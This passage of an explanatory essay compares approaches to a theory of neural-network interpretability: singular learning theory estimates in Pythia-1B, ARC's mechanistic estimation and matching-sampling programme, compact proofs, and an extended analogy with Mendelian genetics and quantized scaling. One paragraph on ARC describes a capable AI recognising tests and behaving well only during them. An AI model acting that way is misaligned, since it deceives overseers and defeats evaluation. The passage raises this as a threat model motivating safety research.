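For a single weight with the loss ½hw², the draws follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nh). Their average loss is ½h × 1/(nh) = 1/(2n), and multiplying by n gives ½. This is the right answer, and it does not depend on the curvature h, as long as there is enough data to detect the curvature.

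For a real network, researchers generate the draws by running gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the trained weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests such methods on networks for which a theorem gives the exact λ. No such check exists for a language model. Ji and colleagues cite two studies that used these estimates. In Hoogland and others (2025), changes in the estimate marked stages of learning in small transformers. Wang and others (2025) used estimates for single attention heads to separate heads with different roles. In 2026, researchers applied these and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but nobody had compared the estimates at that scale with an independently identified mechanism.

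Ji and colleagues made that comparison in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with 154 publicly released training checkpoints. The model had to close nested brackets, which requires matching the most recent one still open. The final model gets this right 59.5% of the time when there are four types of bracket, and in most of its errors it opens another bracket. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the small feedforward networks between them) as the circuit. Removing the directions that stored the open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

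They then measured the geometry around each component's weights and compared it with the effect of switching the component off. In the final model, components with a higher estimated λ tended to matter more for the task, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

The results across training are harder to interpret. When the average curvature around a component's weights changed from one checkpoint to the next, the component's importance tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. However, pairing each component's curvature with the importance of the median component gave 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model and does not show where a mechanism is forming. A count of the directions with substantial curvature, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each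 component. It tracked importance for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues' explanation is that circuit components become more important by growing stronger along directions that were already constrained. In the one-weight example, the estimate of λ is ½ however steep the valley is, so λ would not reflect this growth.

Their measurements also cast doubt on some earlier estimates. With standard settings, the random draws moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the trained solution. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this made the estimate depend only on the prior. When Ji and colleagues restricted the draws to weights that preserved the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. In that region, at least,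 singular learning theory added little to older measures of curvature. The experiment covered one model on one artificial task, so it provides little evidence about whether λ is informative elsewhere.

### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

The free-energy formula describes a learner that considers all possible weights, but gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. The single neuron with one training example ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting values, and the volume of good weights elsewhere does not affect where it ends. The n in the formula is also the number of training examples, whereas researchers observe successive stages as the number of training steps grows.

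The two-layer linear network illustrates the difficulty. It first learns a simple solution with a higher error and later a more complex one with a lower error, which looks like the switch in the free-energy table. But the time of the second drop in error depends on the learning rate and the size of the starting weights, and neither appears in the formula.

Supporters of the theory can reply that training on small random batches adds noise, and that the standard method of Bayesian sampling for networks is gradient descent with noise. Noisy training should find a large region of good weights more easily than a small one and leave it less often. This is plausible, but the noise from batches has a different structure from the noise that correct sampling requires, so the formula's predictions may not hold for ordinary training. A better reply is that λ describes the loss around a set of weights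 regardless of how the network reached them. Researchers can measure λ during ordinary training and see whether it changes when new abilities appear. This justifies using λ as a measurement, but supporters who rely on it give up the claim to predict which solution training will reach.

Singular learning theory aims to contribute to a comprehensive theory by predicting, from the data and the architecture, which solution a learner prefers. *Patterning* goes further and makes λ a target, using measurements of how a network's structure responds to changes in its training data. Most current work, though, starts from trained weights. λ can indicate that a component is heavily constrained, but researchers still have to find out what the component computes, so the theory does not determine when a description of a mechanism is correct.

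### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the weights differently in its programme. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that unrelated things are independent, then correct the estimate when they find a connection. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this the presumption of independence and gives twin primes (primes that differ by 2) as an example.

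The number of twin prime pairs below a million can be estimated from the density of primes. A number near n is prime with a chance of about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a chance of 1/(ln n)², and adding this up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But the two are not independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. Independence would also give a chance of 4/9 that neither number is divisible by 3, but the true share is 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by ¾. Similar corrections for the larger primes bring the total factor to 1.32 and the estimate to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169. Nobody has proved that the estimate stays accurate for larger numbers, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

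ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour by making a first guess and correcting it using structure found in the weights. For example, if one neuron is active on 10% of inputs and another on 20%, the first guess is that both are active on 2%, assuming they are independent. If inspecting the weights shows that the second is active whenever the first is, the estimate becomes 10%. The cumulants that Wu and colleagues pass from layer to layer are a systematic set of such corrections.

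The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate of this kind mechanistic, which roughly means that it is made without assuming unseen cases resemble those already seen. ARC gives an extreme example. Suppose a network takes strings of bits as input, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred random inputs all produce 1. Anyone relying on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would change the output from 0 to 1 only for the hundred inputs it had checked. With 20 input bits, it would return 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until it received an explanation of why the other inputs should also produce 1.

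ARC takes this caution, which seems absurd for an ordinary program, because a capable AI system might recognise tests and behave well only during them. Its behaviour in tests would then be a misleading guide to its behaviour elsewhere. ARC eventually plans to estimate the probability that a model does something catastrophic and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

### Matching random sampling

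To compete with sampling, an estimator must be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that meets this standard, provided the estimator receives a suitable explanation of the network.

ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis suggests that it outputs 1 for 50% of inputs, but the true share is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation is that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

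Progress so far is mostly on random objects. In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on problems such as finding the share of directions that satisfy many randomly chosen constraints. For random networks of width 256, the advantage of Wu and colleagues' method over sampling shrank with depth. It was a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would beat sampling again at a greater width.

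Their results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold and estimated how often a neuron exceeds it. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, sampling is worse than always answering zero once the probability drops below about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate had an error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it remained better than all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

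Depth remains a problem even when the weights are random. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest with AIcrowd to improve the estimates for networks with eight hidden layers (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entries may use any method, including sampling, and roughly as much computation per network as 32,000 ordinary runs.

Trained weights are even harder to handle, because training can create connections that an estimator for random weights would miss. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random.

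ARC expects to need a record of training, made by an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and notes each piece of structure as it forms. This would take about as much computation as the training itself. ARC's reason comes from cryptography, where most researchers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer of the code can learn only what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights could hide structure in the same way, then in the worst case no efficient method could find it by inspecting the weights after training.

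The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher who describes this plan says that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into usable advice, and that continued failure with simple examples would be a "huge red flag". ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It has only begun to consider inputs such as real user messages, whose distribution nobody can write down.

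### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested its standard of explanation on *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks published in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family reads a sequence of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. By ARC's standard, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from its weights.

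The smallest network the post analyses has ten parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers. Because it uses only ReLUs, the difference between its two output scores is a linear function of the inputs within each of six regions. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the score difference is almost proportional to the difference between the inputs, but the coefficients differ in size by about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in a thin wedge where the two numbers are nearly equal. That wedge makes up about 1 in 13,000 cases, very close to the measured error rate.

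ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting to judge whether such an explanation is complete. This method counts, in bits, the surprise from every fact about the weights that the researchers had to check instead of derive. A sign that could have been positive or negative adds one bit, and an agreement to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. The total for this network is about 40 bits. An explanation is complete if its total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and ARC considers it plausible that this explanation meets that standard. The standard rules out explanations that go through every case of a large network, because the list of surprises would be longer than the weights.

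| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Complete, in ARC's judgement |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete; roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial; no competitive estimate |

In the network with 432 parameters, the researchers found that some of the 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. Comparing these quantities shows where the largest number is and what comes second. The researchers understood this well enough to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. By the usual standards of interpretability research, this would be respectable. But most of the other 11 hidden neurons have dense connections that fit no such description, and the small approximation errors add up. The researchers could not use what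 they knew to estimate the original network's accuracy, and they say that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

Even a language model with only a billion parameters is more than two million times larger, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain one by hand. ARC concludes instead that the search for explanations has to be automatic. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely because mathematicians and physicists have almost always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so if gradient descent can find a network that solves a problem, a similar search should be able to find out why it works. He thinks the second bet is less than 50% likely to be right,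 and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

ARC's programme is closer to a theory of interpretability than to a comprehensive theory, since ARC starts from a particular network and asks what an adequate explanation of it would be. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Explanations would then be judged by how good an estimate they make possible rather than by whether they are the only correct ones (their identifiability), so two different explanations that yield equally good estimates would be equally acceptable. However, ARC drops the requirement that people understand the explanation, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

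### Proofs instead of estimates

An estimate that presumes independence can be wrong without warning. The strict alternative is to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. For a finite task, this is always possible by running the network on every input and counting the correct answers. For a network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is long and gives no insight, and a language model has far too many possible inputs. A shorter proof has to use facts about the weights to cover many inputs at once, and the bound it proves is usually weaker.

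Suppose a network answers correctly whenever its margin is positive, and the margin is 3 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Each error term e equals 1.25 on half of the inputs and −1.25 on the other half. The answer is then wrong only if all three errors are negative on the same input, which would make the margin −0.75.

| What one knows or assumes | Conclusion about accuracy | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the range of each error | At least 0% | Yes |
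| The errors are independent | 87.5% | No |
| e₁ and e₂ always have opposite signs | 100% | Yes |
| The result for every single input | Exact | Yes |

The first proof is short, but its bound is too loose to be useful because it has to allow for the worst value of every error at the same time. The third is almost as short, and its bound is tight because it uses a fact about how the network works. Length and tightness together therefore measure how well someone understands the network, and a researcher who has misunderstood the mechanism cannot complete the proof.

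Gross and others (2024) applied this idea to small transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. They wrote many different proofs of the networks' accuracy and compared the proofs' length with the tightness of their bounds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle, given in the first row of the table, was that a description of a mechanism leaves out many small errors with no apparent pattern, and a proof must allow for the case where they all add up in the worst direction. In a deeper network, these allowances accumulate from layer to layer until the bound guarantees nothing. ARC therefore settles for estimates in which unexplained errors mostly cancel.

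Compact proofs come closest to a theory of interpretability in the strict sense, because they test a description of a network without relying on anyone's judgement. However, the test covers only what the theorem states. A proof that a network is 95% accurate on a given set of inputs does not show what the network does on the remaining 5%. Proving that a language model rarely gives harmful advice would first require a mathematical definition of harmful advice.

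## Mendelian genetics before the structure of DNA was known

The Alignment Research Center and researchers who write compact proofs start from a network's weights, the lowest level of description available. From 1900 to 1953, geneticists accurately predicted the results of breeding experiments without knowing the structure of the genetic material. If network theorists could do the same, they would not have to account for every weight before making predictions.

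### Counting peas

In *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (1866), the friar Gregor Mendel describes crossing varieties of pea that differed in seven traits. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, the hybrid seeds were all round. When the hybrids fertilised themselves, wrinkled seeds reappeared among their offspring. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The other six traits gave ratios between 2.82 and 3.16.

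A simple assumption explains these numbers. Each plant has two copies of a factor (later called a gene) and passes on one of them at random to each offspring. Call the copy for round seeds A and the copy for wrinkled seeds a. A hybrid has one of each, so its offspring fall into four equally likely groups:

| | A from the pollen | a from the pollen |
|---|---|---|
| A from the egg | AA, round | Aa, round |
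| a from the egg | Aa, round | aa, wrinkled |

One copy of A is enough to make a seed round, so the expected ratio of round to wrinkled seeds is 3 to 1, or 5,493 round seeds out of 7,324. Chance alone would typically shift this count by about 37, and Mendel's count was off by 19.

The assumption also predicts that a third of the round seeds are AA and two thirds are Aa, although the two types look the same. Mendel tested this by growing 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 193 produced only round seeds and 372 produced both round and wrinkled seeds, compared with expected numbers of 188 and 377.

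For two traits, Mendel's results fit the further assumption that a plant passes on each trait independently of the other. The probabilities then multiply. A seed is round with probability ¾ and yellow with probability ¾, so it is both with probability 9/16. The full ratio is 9:3:3:1, and Mendel's 556 seeds came close to it:

| Seeds | Expected share | Expected number | Mendel's count |
|---|---|---|---|
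| Round and yellow | 9/16 | 313 | 315 |
| Round and green | 3/16 | 104 | 108 |
| Wrinkled and yellow | 3/16 | 104 | 101 |
| Wrinkled and green | 1/16 | 35 | 32 |

In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Mendel's results as a whole fit the theory too well to be honest counts. Historians still debate this, but other breeders have obtained the same ratios many times, so the theory doesn't depend on Mendel's data.

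The rule covers far more cases than Mendel could test. Parents that differ in n traits have 3ⁿ types of descendants, or 2,187 for seven traits, and the rule gives the expected share of each. Mendel also calculated that if hybrids and their descendants keep self-fertilising, only 2 plants in 2,048 will still be hybrids for a given trait after ten generations.

According to *How Mendel’s Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* (van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis, 2018), nobody appreciated this work during Mendel's lifetime, and it came to light only in 1900.

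### A map from counting flies

Breeders soon found traits that were not inherited independently. William Bateson and Reginald Punnett found that certain traits in sweet peas tended to stay together, according to ROTEL's *Thomas Hunt Morgan and Alfred Sturtevant*, a chapter in an open textbook. Thomas Hunt Morgan explained such cases by linkage, meaning that the genes for both traits lie on the same chromosome, a threadlike structure in the cell nucleus. The theory that chromosomes carry the hereditary material dates to work by Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton between 1902 and 1904 (*Celebrating 70 years of DNA discovery*). Morgan doubted the theory until his own experiments with fruit flies convinced him in 1910.

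Linked genes do not always stay together. Before a parent passes on a chromosome, the two members of a pair can exchange pieces, which separates genes that had been on the same chromosome. Morgan suggested in 1911 that this recombination happens more often the farther apart two genes are. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in his laboratory, realised that he could use how often genes recombined to work out their order, and he did so that night.

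Sturtevant published the result in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913). For each pair of genes, he divided the number of recombinant flies by the total number of offspring and treated the percentage as a distance. If three genes lie in the order A, B, C, the distance from A to C should be the sum of the other two. He found 1.0% recombination between yellow body and white eyes, 29.7% between white eyes and vermilion eyes, 3.0% between vermilion eyes and miniature wings, and 26.9% between vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings. Adding these up puts the genes at 0, 1.0, 30.7, 33.7 and 57.6. (There are five positions for six genes because two genes for eye colour never separated.)

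Four measurements determine the map, so Sturtevant's measurements for other pairs can test it:

| Pair | Distance on the map | Measured recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow body, vermilion eyes | 30.7 | 32.2% |
| White eyes, miniature wings | 32.7 | 33.7% |
| Yellow body, miniature wings | 33.7 | 35.5% |
| White eyes, rudimentary wings | 56.6 | 45.2% |
| Yellow body, rudimentary wings | 57.6 | 37.6% |

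The map works well for the first three pairs and fails for the two longest distances. Sturtevant knew that this was because a chromosome pair can exchange pieces twice between two genes, which brings the genes back together, so the fly does not count as a recombinant. If recombination occurs independently in two neighbouring stretches, with probabilities r and s, the outer genes separate with probability r + s − 2rs. For white eyes and rudimentary wings, this gives 0.297 + 0.269 − 0.160 = 0.406, much closer to the measured 0.452 than the simple sum of 0.566.

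Later data changed the distances only slightly. A map in *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, a textbook by Morgan's group, puts white eyes at 1.5, vermilion eyes at 33.0 and miniature wings at 36.1. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) plots the classical positions of genes on this chromosome against their positions in the DNA sequence. Across the central region, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line (r² of about 0.99). By counting flies, geneticists had measured relative distances along a molecule decades before anyone knew it was DNA.

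### "Real or purely fictitious"

Morgan won a Nobel Prize in 1933, largely for this work. In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine* (1934), he said geneticists had not agreed whether genes were "real or purely fictitious". For breeding experiments, he said, it made no difference whether a gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle. Either way, a geneticist could assign it to a place on a particular chromosome. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* calls early genetics "purely instrumental", meaning that geneticists used the gene as a conceptual tool for making predictions, whatever they believed about its physical basis.

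This tool also worked for traits that vary continuously, such as height, which many biologists had taken as evidence against Mendel. In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918), Fisher showed that many genes with small effects would produce smooth variation. If ten genes affect height, everyone has two copies of each, and each copy has an even chance of adding one centimetre, then the 20 copies add 10 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Even with only ten genes, the distribution looks much like a bell curve. A child inherits half of each parent's copies, so with random mating and no other influences on height, the correlation between parent and child is exactly ½. Fisher could derive such correlations for many kinds of relatives without identifying any genes for height.

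By the early 1940s, geneticists could predict the proportions of different offspring, the share of plants or animals that carried a hidden trait, the recombination rate of an untested pair of genes, and the resemblance between relatives. They did not know how a gene affects the organism, how a cell copies it, what physically changes when it mutates, or why cells with the same genes develop differently. UNSW Embryology's *Embryology History* quotes Morgan's guess, from his Nobel lecture, that "different batteries of genes" might become active one after another in an embryo, but he could not find out how by crossing flies.

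Still, the theory narrowed the search for the genetic material. It had to be stable but change occasionally, and cells had to copy both the original and changed versions faithfully at each division. It also had to fit Sturtevant's finding that genes lie in a line along chromosomes. Hermann Muller, who had worked with Morgan, emphasised in the 1920s how unusual it was for a material to copy its own errors.

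In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty transformed living bacteria that had no capsule by adding an extract from dead bacteria that had one. The transformed bacteria grew capsules, and so did their descendants. Enzymes that break down protein or RNA did not stop the transformation, but enzyme preparations that break down DNA did. This was strong evidence that DNA carried the trait, although some biologists suspected that traces of protein remained in the extract. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands with four kinds of bases, in which A always pairs with T and G with C. Each strand therefore determines the other, so a cell can copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. A mutation could be a wrong base, which the cell would then copy like any other.

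The structure of DNA answered questions that geneticists had been asking for decades. Someone who discovered it without knowing any genetics would have had less reason to care how the bases pair.

### The variation that Mendel left out

Mendel got clear ratios partly because he chose his material carefully. An older translation of his paper, *Experiments in Plant Hybridization*, reports that he tested 34 varieties of pea for two years and kept 22. He excluded traits whose differences were of a "more or less" nature because he could not sort plants reliably by them. Some variation remained within his categories. Yellow seeds ranged from pale yellow to orange, and green seeds varied in intensity.

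The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected to these categories in 1902. He published photographs of peas from commercial varieties, showing a continuous range of colours from green to yellow and of shapes from smooth to wrinkled. He thought Mendel's categories hid this variation and encouraged biologists to treat a factor as having a fixed effect, when its effect could depend on the plant's ancestry and environment. Weldon died in 1906 with a book on the subject unfinished. The historian Gregory Radick argues in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023) that Weldon's criticism deserved more attention than it got, and that biology teaching still gives too much weight to Mendel's tidy cases.

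Weldon was right that the peas varied within each group, but this doesn't refute the ratios. Mendel only needed to tell the two groups apart, and the 3:1 ratio still holds if shade within the yellow group depends on other genes or on the weather. Fisher later brought such variation into the theory. Weldon's objection is stronger against the conclusion, drawn from the ratios, that a single gene determines colour or shape regardless of circumstances.

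Interpretability researchers face the same temptation. Someone who sorts prompts into "honest" and "dishonest" and finds a direction in a model's activations that separates them may not notice that it responds differently to white lies and to fraud. Researchers also tend to publish the clearest circuits. Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on addition failed a strict test for the circular embeddings the task is known for. Discarding those networks would leave a set that, like Mendel's peas, is useful for finding a law but isn't representative.

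### Did molecular biology replace the older theory?

Philosophers disagree about whether classical genetics was reduced to molecular biology after the structure of DNA was discovered in 1953. On a standard account, one theory reduces to another if its laws can be derived from the other's, using principles that link their terms. Physicists derive laws about the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules in roughly this way, and it may seem obvious that Mendel's laws follow from facts about DNA.

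Philip Kitcher argued in *1953 and All That* (1984) that Mendelian genetics cannot be reduced to molecular biology. He claimed that nobody can complete the statement "a stretch of DNA is a gene if and only if…" in purely molecular terms, because the stretches that count as genes have no common molecular structure. He also argued that deriving Mendel's rules from molecular biology would not explain them better. Genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently because cells pair up chromosomes and then separate each pair. The same pattern would occur whatever the chromosomes were made of. A description of every molecule would include this process but obscure it with detail.

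Kenneth Waters replied in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive* (1990) that classical geneticists claimed only that a difference in a gene causes a difference in a trait when other genes and the environment are held constant. They never claimed that a gene produces a trait by itself. Molecular biologists can identify these genetic differences and explain their effects, so Waters concluded that the reduction succeeds in the respects that matter.

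Mendel's wrinkled peas support both Waters and Kitcher. In 1990, Madan Bhattacharyya and others found that in wrinkled peas, an extra piece of DNA about 800 bases long disrupts the gene for an enzyme involved in making starch. Seeds without a working copy of the gene contain more sugar, take up more water and shrink when they dry. One working copy makes enough enzyme for a round seed, which is why round is dominant. Waters had this kind of explanation in mind. But the extra DNA does not explain why a quarter of the seeds are wrinkled; that explanation still requires Kitcher's pairing and separation.

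Both kinds of explanation have parallels in networks. An interchange intervention, which replaces one activation with its value from another input, tests the kind of claim about differences that Waters describes. The largest-margin argument for addition networks is closer to Kitcher's explanation, because it explains why many networks with different weights all use waves. A complete list of one network's weights would not reveal that reason. Knowing the lowest level therefore does not make a higher-level theory redundant, but Kitcher's argument applies only if such a theory already exists.

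### What would count as a gene, a cross or a ratio?

A former molecular systems biologist made the comparison to Mendel in a comment on the 2023 essay *on developing a mathematical theory of interpretability*, which never mentions genetics. He suggested that, to the extent that Mendel understood inheritance before anyone knew the structure of DNA, people might gain insights about networks without building a theory from the ground up. He thought the author wanted a ground-up theory. The author's reply didn't address Mendel.

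The commenter made the comparison in a single sentence and didn't say what would correspond to the gene. Elsewhere he recommended starting with features, their importance and their sparsity, and looking for laws in those terms that also hold for larger networks. Features are the natural candidate because, like genes, they are hidden units that people infer from visible effects.

Mendel had good evidence that his factors were units. The factor for wrinkled seeds could have no visible effect in a hybrid and still produce fully wrinkled seeds in the next generation, so it had not blended with the factor for round seeds. Features in superposition do not stay separate in this way, because two of them can add up to the same activation as a third, as in the pentagon model of Elhage and colleagues. Mendel chose which traits to count, but the number of seed shapes did not depend on how he counted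 them. The number of features does depend on the method. Training a sparse autoencoder with a longer list of directions usually yields more features, often because one direction has split into several.

A better test for units would work like Mendel's 9:3:3:1 ratio. Mendel could calculate the outcome for two traits from the outcomes for each alone, and Sturtevant could measure how far linked genes departed from that prediction. Suppose amplifying one feature raises the probability of a rude answer and amplifying another raises the probability of an answer in French. If researchers could predict how often an answer is both rude and in French from the separate effects, or from a short list of known exceptions, they would have reason to treat the two features as units. They can test individual pairs this way, but they have no general law for the results.

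Mendel's crosses have at least two possible counterparts in neural network research. One is swapping activations between inputs, which resembles replacing one version of a gene with another. This shows how a single network works, whereas Mendel's ratios describe a population. The other is training many networks from the same set-up with different random starting values. The share that learns the Clock method of addition rather than the Pizza method would then be something like Mendel's share of round seeds. Measuring such shares would not yet give a law like Mendel's, because his 3:1 ratio follows from each plant having two copies of a gene and passing on either with equal probability, and nobody has an equally simple account of how random starting values affect a network.

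Scaling laws are simple and quantitative, like Mendel's ratios, but their exponents change with the training text, while the 3:1 ratio applies to every trait Mendel tested and to many other species. The edge of stability is closer to Mendel's ratios in this respect, because its threshold contains no fitted constant. But it describes curvature during training, and it doesn't imply an unobserved unit, as Mendel's ratios implied hereditary factors.

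### Discrete skills behind a smooth curve

The most developed proposal for a gene-like unit comes from Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), they propose that what a network learns comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. A quantum can be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list. (The name refers to the quanta of energy in physics.) Their quantization hypothesis has three parts:

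1. The performance of a network depends on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which prediction problems require each quantum follows a power law.

In the simplest version, every example requires exactly one quantum, and the share of examples that require the kth most common one is

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

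where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that the loss is a on examples whose quantum the network has learned, and b on the others. After learning the first n quanta, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

With α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, the loss is simply the share of examples whose quantum is still missing:

| Quanta learned | Average loss |
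|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Each quantum causes a jump in performance on the examples that depend on it, but after the first few, each jump is too small to show in average performance. Fisher similarly explained smooth variation in height as the combined effect of discrete genes.

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the formula becomes a scaling law in which the reducible loss falls as size to the power −α. For data, suppose that a network learns a quantum once it has trained on τ examples that use it. With D examples, it learns the quanta for which Dpₖ is at least τ, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The hypothesis therefore predicts the data exponent from the size exponent.

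The constants for Chinchilla allow a rough check. The 2022 fit has a size exponent of 0.339, which implies a data exponent of 0.253, and the fitted data exponent was 0.285. The corrected 2024 fit has a size exponent of 0.348, which implies 0.258, but the fitted value was 0.366. The simplest version of the hypothesis therefore gets the data exponent wrong on the better estimate. This is not decisive, because such fits often leave the constants uncertain, and the prediction would change if quanta required different amounts of resources.

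Michaud and co-authors first tested the idea on artificial data made of many small tasks. Each task used a different set of bits, and the network had to compute whether an odd number of them were 1. The task frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual tasks abruptly, mostly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell roughly as predicted. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has quanta, since the experimenters had built the separate tasks into the data.

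They then looked at how well Pythia language models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a certain size, and for others it fell gradually. Michaud and co-authors described this difference with terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if its loss depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. To find the quanta, they grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, reasoning that such tokens rely on the same parts of the network. Some groups were easy to recognise, including one for continuing numerical sequences and one for predicting line breaks in text with lines of a fixed length. Group sizes fell off roughly as a power law, though somewhat more steeply than the scaling exponent implied.

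This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence geneticists had for genes. Fisher could explain smooth variation by discrete factors because Mendel had already isolated factors one at a time and shown that they obeyed a law. Most of the evidence for quanta is a smooth curve that discrete steps would produce, but other mechanisms, such as superposition, can produce the same curve. The clustering method does not determine the number of quanta either, because the researchers choose the number of groups. The monogenic tokens are more important evidence because the average curve could not have revealed them. A stronger test would be to predict which quantum a slightly larger model will gain, and then find its circuit.

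### Known weights, missing laws

The comparison with Mendel fails in a basic respect. Early geneticists had a quantitative law but no mechanism. By contrast, researchers know every weight in a neural network and the exact rule that changed it, but have few laws about what the trained network contains. Genetics shows that a theory can succeed before its underlying mechanism is known, but this does not guarantee that a higher-level theory exists whenever the mechanism is known.

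Network theorists are in a position closer to that of today's geneticists, who can read a person's complete DNA sequence but often cannot predict a trait from it. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and others reported a study of 5.4 million people that found about 12,000 DNA variants associated with height. Together, the variants accounted for around 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and for less in other groups. The prediction is statistical and relies on a very large sample, and nobody knows how most of the variants affect growth. Scaling laws are more like this kind of result than like Mendel's 3:1 ratio.

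Mendel was also lucky in what he studied. Cells pass on either gene of a pair with almost equal probability, which gave him a simple law to discover. When he crossed hawkweeds after his work on peas, the hybrids did not follow the pattern, and biologists later found that hawkweeds often produce seeds without fertilisation. Addition networks could likewise turn out to be typical of neural networks, as peas were of inheritance, or an exception like hawkweeds. The commenter on the 2023 essay worried about going straight from toy models to large language models, which he compared to going from the study of viruses to ecology. He recommended studying slightly messier networks in between.

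Neural network researchers have advantages that Mendel lacked. He had to wait a year for each generation of peas, and he couldn't see which factors a seed contained. They can train thousands of small networks in a day, change one variable at a time and inspect every weight afterwards. These are good conditions for finding simple laws about internal units, if such laws exist at that scale. But a single training run for the largest language models can take months, so a law found in small networks would have to hold across a much greater range of sizes than anyone could test directly.

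## Comparisons with physics: heat, spectra and turbulence

In physics, as in genetics, people have sometimes found good laws before they knew the mechanism. There is also an opposite case, where people have known the equations since the nineteenth century but still cannot work out most of their consequences. Simon and colleagues named learning mechanics after branches of physics and compare the two throughout their paper. Some of their comparisons are mathematically exact, while others only give reason for hope.

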